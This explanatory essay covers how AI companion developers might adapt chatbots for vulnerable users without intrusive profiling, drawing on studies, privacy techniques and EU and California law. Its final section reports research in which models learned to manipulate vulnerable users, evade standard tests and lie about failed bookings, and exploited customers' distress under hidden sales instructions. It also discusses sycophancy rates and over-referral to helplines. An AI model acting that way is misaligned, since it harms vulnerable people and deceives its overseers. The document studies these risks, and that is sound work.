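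The researchers had enough data on 19 of the events to analyse Reddit communities devoted to the products. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, and used software to estimate the daily share that expressed anxiety, loneliness or other distress. They then used a model to project each community's earlier trend forward, adjusting for what was happening on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and estimated the jump in distress on the day of the change.

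| Type of expression | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

The increase in suicidal expression is uncertain because its interval includes zero. It is also small in absolute terms. If 1% of posts had contained such language, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to 1.11%.

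The size of the increase depended on the kind of change. When a company removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after other changes (interval 10% to 91%). When a company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more (7% to 108%). Some of these differences faded over the following two weeks.

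These results don't show that individual users became more distressed, because upset people may post more after a change, which would by itself raise the share of distressed posts. Do and colleagues included most events only if users had visibly complained, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. The researchers found no clear difference for events that affected children or other vulnerable groups, but with only 19 events to separate four risk factors, they could easily have missed one.

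The study still bears on tailoring, because making a chatbot less affectionate towards vulnerable users is a disruption aimed at the people least able to cope with it. Five of the 30 events narrowed what users could discuss or receive while leaving the companion available. All five were for safety or compliance and restricted something that sustained the relationship, and none came with adequate warning. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

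A trial has to last long enough to separate the initial shock of a change from its lasting effect. If a plainer manner raises an attached user's loneliness by 0.3 SD for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.05 SD for the next 50, the user is less lonely on average over the year, but a two-week trial would show only the harm. Later improvement doesn't make up for a crisis in those first two weeks, so the stopping rules should apply from the first day. The developer can also analyse new users separately, since they have no earlier version to miss, and randomly assign existing users to an abrupt change or a gradual one with notice.

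## Adapting a model's behaviour without intrusive profiling

A developer that wants to treat vulnerable users differently has to decide how much to find out about them. At one extreme, it learns nothing and makes the model safer for everybody. At the other, it keeps a file on each user and updates it after every chat.

Jonas, an invented user, works from home in a city where he knows hardly anyone. Every night from ten until one he talks to an AI companion about his day, football and the series he is watching. He never mentions suicide and wouldn't call himself unwell. The developer doesn't know whether the companion is keeping him from sleep and friendships or whether he would otherwise spend those three hours alone watching television, and Jonas may not know either.

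The table lists the developer's options roughly in order of how much the developer must know about Jonas. It leaves out the chats themselves, which the developer may store under any option.

| Option | What it collects | How long it needs the data | Who can see it | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | Nothing extra | Not applicable | Nobody | Nothing |
| Settings and goals | What Jonas enters | Until he deletes it | Jonas and the developer | Problems he already recognises |
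| Response to the present conversation | Labels on tonight's messages | Until the chat ends | Software, and sometimes human reviewers | Distress he puts into words |
| Usage limits or reminders | Minutes of use | A day | The developer | Long sessions |
| Age bands | An age bracket, sometimes from an ID or face scan | As long as the account exists | The developer, and whoever checks the age | Whether he is a minor |
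| Signals on the device | Months of usage patterns | Until he wipes them | Anyone who can unlock his phone | Gradual change on that phone |
| Lasting risk score | A score and the history behind it | Months or years | Staff, courts, hackers and any future owner | Gradual change on all his devices |

### Defaults and goals

With safer defaults, Jonas's companion would still talk about football at midnight. But when he said good night, it would say good night back instead of asking one more question. It wouldn't claim to miss him or tell him it understands him better than his sister does.

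Current models have a lot of room to improve on three behaviours that developers could fix without knowing anything about the user. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in six-turn conversations with simulated users. On one test, the models avoided inviting the user to keep talking or come back in only 1.7% of conversations, avoided pet names in 13.3%, and avoided encouraging social isolation in 23.3%. The simulated users put pressure on the models, so these aren't the rates in ordinary chats.

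The same goes for the app around the model. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) criticises Character.AI for exploiting people's attachment with a pop-up asking if they were sure they wanted to delete their accounts. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that regulators stop companies from judging emotional support by time spent, messages sent or return visits.

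A single default fails when people need different things. A model plain enough that Jonas stops chatting and goes to bed might be too cold for someone else, and no default can adjust if his three hours of use become five.

Jonas could also tell the companion what he wants from it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people want now from what they want on reflection, giving the example of someone who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. One afternoon, Jonas might ask the companion to wind down their conversations at midnight and to check on Thursdays whether he has rung his sister. The companion would then be helping him meet his own goals rather than the developer's idea of a healthy life.

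The weakness is that Jonas can switch the goal off at five past midnight. The developer could delay any loosening of a goal until the next day, so that what he decided in the afternoon still applies that night. That doesn't help people who see no problem with their use and never set a goal.

### Responding to the present conversation

A model can respond to what a user has just written without keeping any record of them. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm. If it detects any, a banner lists helplines for the user's country.

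Anthropic's published tests cover its Claude 4.5 models, which newer ones have since replaced. The models responded appropriately at least 98.6% of the time to a single message that showed clear risk. In longer conversations, where the risk emerged gradually, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 78%, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

Another of Anthropic's tests matters more for Jonas, who isn't in crisis but might have a companion that agrees with everything he says. Anthropic gave its models real conversations begun by older versions and checked whether they would correct any flattery or false agreement. Opus 4.5 did so in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad behaviour. It attributes the low figures to a trade-off between warmth and pushback,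 and found that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive.

ChatGPT is trained to steer emotionally reliant users towards other people, so if Jonas wrote that he had nobody else to talk to, it might ask about his sister.

A user who is growing attached may still write about football on most nights, which gives the model no sign of attachment to respond to. OpenAI saw signs of heightened attachment in 0.15% of weekly users but in only 0.03% of messages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If attached users send at least as many messages as other people, no more than a fifth of their messages show these signs. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) similarly found that people's reliance on chatbots had escalated well before any acute distress. Reading one conversation at a time therefore works much better for detecting crises than for detecting slow dependence.

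Responding to a single conversation can still expose a lot of private information. For adults who have named a trusted contact, OpenAI's software looks for serious signs of self-harm and tells the user that it may alert that person. Trained staff then review the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target, and decide whether to send the alert. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and gets no transcript. But staff may have read what the user wrote, and users should know this before they sign up.

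### Time limits and age bands

Minutes of use are easy to measure and reveal little about a person, but they are a poor guide to harm. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' accounts of their chatbot use suggested that frequency and changes in behaviour over time may indicate dependence better than session length. Jonas's three hours could be a stable habit or part of a steep increase, and a timer that resets each day can't distinguish the two.

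A reminder also has to come at a useful moment. California's first companion chatbot law requires one every three hours for known minors. On that schedule, Jonas would see the reminder just as he was going to bed.

A hard cut-off would get Jonas offline sooner, but it could hurt people who are more attached than he is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes a user who woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. It also quotes someone who had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, so leaving heavy users alone isn't safe either. For Jonas, prompts to stop that he chose himself, followed by a slower and less eager companion after midnight, seem better than a locked screen, which he could get round by opening another app.

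Using age bands requires more information about the user. It would make no difference for an adult like Jonas, but a large one if he were 16. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and capped their use at two hours a day while it phased the change in. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults, and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. As of March 2026, the requirement still relied on self-reported age, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

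Age checks can exclude adults by mistake or make them hand over an ID to a company they don't trust. The Stanford workshop report that Linthicum helped write favours one check on the device over a separate check in every app, but notes that no trusted third party yet offers this at scale.

A model that knows a user's age won't necessarily use that information well. In ImpactBench, the models did better with teenagers than with adults on average, but worse on some tests of emotional dependence. With teenagers, they were 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support without encouraging dependence, and 10 points more likely to claim feelings about the user. Both comparisons used only 30 conversations per age group, so a 10-point difference is three conversations. These results justify a larger test, but they don't show that models are generally worse for teenagers.

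### Signals on the phone and lasting scores

Detecting that Jonas has gone from 20 minutes a night to three hours requires a record of his earlier use. His phone could store that record, including how often he opens the app and how late he stops. If his use had doubled since spring, the phone could show a prompt offering to set a finishing time, without informing the developer that the prompt had appeared.

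Keeping the label on the phone no longer protects privacy once the model has to behave differently. Most companion models run on the developer's servers, so the phone would have to request a more careful version, and the request would reveal the label to the developer. The phone also can't record what Jonas does on his laptop, and a partner or parent who picks up the phone might find the record.

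A lasting risk score on the developer's servers avoids the laptop problem. It could reflect both Jonas's longer sessions and his no longer mentioning his sister, and the model could then bring her up or gradually become less affectionate. But the score might still mark him as fragile in August even if he had made friends in June. It would also do more damage than anything else on the list if it leaked, and a later owner of the company could use it for another purpose.

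OpenAI's safety summaries, which are notes that carry warning signs between ChatGPT conversations, are the nearest published example, though they are much narrower than a general risk score. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, but its announcement doesn't give the length. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so ChatGPT would have none about Jonas.

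In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can carry over into later chats. OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the summaries improved them by 52% across separate conversations about harming others. The company doesn't give starting rates, so readers can't tell how many responses were still unsafe.

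For someone like Jonas, a lasting score adds little to what his phone could work out. I would therefore

 try defaults, goals and the phone first, and keep records on a server only for crises, where missing a warning sign can cost a life.

### Learning about groups without reading chats

A developer still has to find out whether any of this helps people like Jonas, and it can do so without its staff reading his conversations.

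The most direct way to estimate who is helped and who is harmed is a research panel, whose members agree to share their chats and answer regular surveys. Researchers can then connect what people said with how lonely they were a month later. But volunteers differ from other users, as Zhang and colleagues found with donated Character.AI chats. Jonas's chats would also include details of his sister's divorce, and nobody would have asked her permission. The Stanford report calls for more partnerships between companies and universities, since companies hold the data and academics are more independent.

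Aggregated analysis covers far more people. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model summarise each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries, describes each group and discards groups that are too small. Using Clio, Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in under 10% of coaching and counselling conversations. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Anthropic also found that long coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship.

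Automated labels are sometimes wrong. In Anthropic's validation, Claude and human raters agreed on the type of emotional conversation 84.3% of the time, so many of the chats labelled as a rare type, such as companionship, could be misfiled. Clio also can't show how people fare after a chat ends.

#### Differential privacy

Even aggregate statistics can reveal private information about one person. If a company publishes the number of lonely users in a small town before and after one person joins, the difference shows whether that person reported being lonely. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this risk by adding random noise to published results.

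Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Jonas can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Someone who sees the result can therefore learn very little about him in particular.

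To publish a count with this guarantee, the developer can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is 10 here. About 95% of the time, the noise changes the count by no more than 30. If 5,000 of 20,000 users are lonely, the published count will probably be between 4,970 and 5,030. But for a vulnerable group in which 12 of 50 users are lonely, it could be anywhere from −18 to 42, a range too wide to be useful.

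The same thing happens in a trial. Suppose about half of users are lonely, and the developer compares the share of lonely users under two versions of a companion, adding this noise to each count.

| Users per version | Standard error from sampling | Extra error from privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 200 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |

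The noise added to a count to protect privacy doesn't shrink with the group, so it distorts results most for small groups, which include the people the developer most needs to study. With 20,000 users per version, the noise has almost no effect on accuracy, but with 200 it is twice as large as the sampling error.

Small groups face two further problems. Each new breakdown of the same people weakens their privacy protection. To publish ten counts about a group with a total ε of 0.1, the developer has to add ten times as much noise to each as it would to a single count. Heavy users also contribute more data. If the guarantee covers single conversations and Jonas has 30 in a month, the factor of 1.105 becomes e³, or about 20, for all of them together. The developer therefore has to make the guarantee cover each person, by limiting how much data one user can contribute or by adding more noise.

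For rare groups, a consenting panel is usually the better choice. Its members can agree to more precise analysis under strict access rules, while differential privacy protects statistics about everyone else.

### Testing models on simulated vulnerable users

Developers can also test a model on invented people before real people use it. *INTIMA* (2025) has 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companions, including a category for users' vulnerabilities. *CompanionBench* (2026) has 1,000 scenarios in Chinese and English, with simulated users who each talk to the model for 20 turns. Each simulated user has a set attachment style, such as secure or fearful, and holds back some information at first. Developers could easily add a user like Jonas.

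*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on health and money, not companionship, but its results complicate the aim of collecting as little personal information as possible. Professionals described clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered questions that contained no personal details, and another model rated the safety of each answer, once without a client profile and once with one. For highly vulnerable clients, the average rating fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

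Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the client to the question. They tried facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and facts that professionals considered most relevant. Neither set fully closed the gap. This suggests that a model needs a lot of information about someone to advise them safely, or that it should ask more questions before it answers. But the researchers didn't check the ratings against those of human experts, and a model rating answers for a client described as fragile may give any answer a lower score.

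On four of ImpactBench's measures, several human experts rated the same conversations, and the automated judge agreed with the majority 83.3% of the time. The experts often disagreed with one another, particularly over what counts as helping someone learn.

A benchmark that tests only for harm can also reward unnecessary caution. A model could score well by sending Jonas to a helpline whenever he mentioned a bad day. Anthropic, which has offered $5 million for independent evaluations of well-being, asks applicants to test for excessive refusals as well as harm.

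### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about health, including mental health. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, and for a companion app the most likely one is the user's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data from which someone could infer sensitive facts. A score for Jonas's risk of depression is almost certainly health data, though a record that he chats for three hours is not in itself. Settings and on-device signals can reduce what a company holds, but any chat in which Jonas describes his health is also sensitive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would add some exceptions for AI but keep the basic ban.

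Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in ways that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm. It may not help Jonas, however, because the Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from "social or economic situation" on the grounds that anyone can experience it. A companion that used manipulative or deceptive techniques on lonely people could still fall under a separate ban in the same article.

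California has two companion chatbot laws. The first, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Companies have extra duties towards users they know are minors, such as the three-hour reminder. The law applies to any system that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. According to a California State Assembly analysis, companies must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, without any personal information about users.

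Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It replaces the earlier duties towards minors with stricter ones (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of the new duties begin that July. Companies that allow child users will have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off lasting memory and push notifications by default. In an imminent crisis, they must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The benefit of turning off memory is uncertain, since Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of memory on adults' health.

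Like the other options, Adam's Law makes companies either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, a phone's operating system will pass on one of four age brackets instead of a birth date. On the web, companies may have to use face scans, government IDs or cryptographic proofs of age, because the state's proposed rules don't accept a user's stated age. If a company chose to protect everyone instead, Jonas, who is 38, would get the children's defaults.

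### Objections to inferring vulnerability

Privacy advocates can fairly object that inferring vulnerability is itself profiling, even if the resulting risk score is meant to keep users safe. Their objection fits the GDPR's definition of profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as health or behaviour.

A companion that remembers Jonas's birthday, his team and his sister's name already holds a detailed profile of him, and refusing to use it for his protection wouldn't make it less intrusive. Instead, the companion should limit each inference to what the response needs. Suggesting a time to stop requires a usage count on his phone, and asking how he is requires only tonight's chat. Neither justifies a permanent label, and a developer should create one only if it can name a response that needs it.

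Labels can also be wrong. Jonas might be a night-shift nurse on leave or a disabled man whose friends live online, and he might resent a machine that keeps steering him towards a social life he already has or doesn't want. At worst, a wrong label could cut off his access to something he relies on. Any detector will flag some people wrongly, so the response should do them little harm. The model can ask Jonas instead of telling him, and he should be able to see the label, correct it and turn the response off. Crises are an exception, because an unwanted helpline number does him very little harm.

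### When the same signal helps to exploit people

A signal used to identify and protect lonely users could also be used to target them with a sales pitch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could learn similar targeting without anyone intending it.

In one study, researchers repeatedly retrained a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the change.

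The harmful behaviour was difficult to fix. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

Those users were simulated and the model is now very old, but newer research has found exploitation without any such training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model wouldn't normally recommend. Customers sent pairs of messages that differed in one sentence. For example, a customer said in one message that money was extremely tight and in the other that it wasn't an issue.

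Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it. Among the nine open-weight models, the instruction increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. The effects were at least about twice as large in the newest Gemini model tested. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the instruction, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

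Having nobody to talk to made no difference overall, which is mildly reassuring for Jonas. But when models did exploit isolation, they most often offered themselves as someone the customer could rely on. That tactic has limited use in selling an airline voucher, but it is close to what a companion app sells. Jiang and colleagues tested single replies about everyday decisions and didn't measure whether customers gave in, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to companion apps.

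They also trained detectors to tell exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones. The best were right about 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. The detectors also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of others, perhaps because comforting and manipulative sentences can use similar words.

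In these tests, a single sentence from the customer was enough to enable exploitation, with no stored profile. Keeping risk scores would make exploitation easier, but a developer can't prevent it just by not keeping them. The developer also has to keep any signal of vulnerability away from teams working to increase sales, ratings or time spent, and from training that optimises for them. It can run the paired test on its own companion by sending two messages that differ only in whether Jonas is lonely and comparing how hard the replies push him to subscribe.
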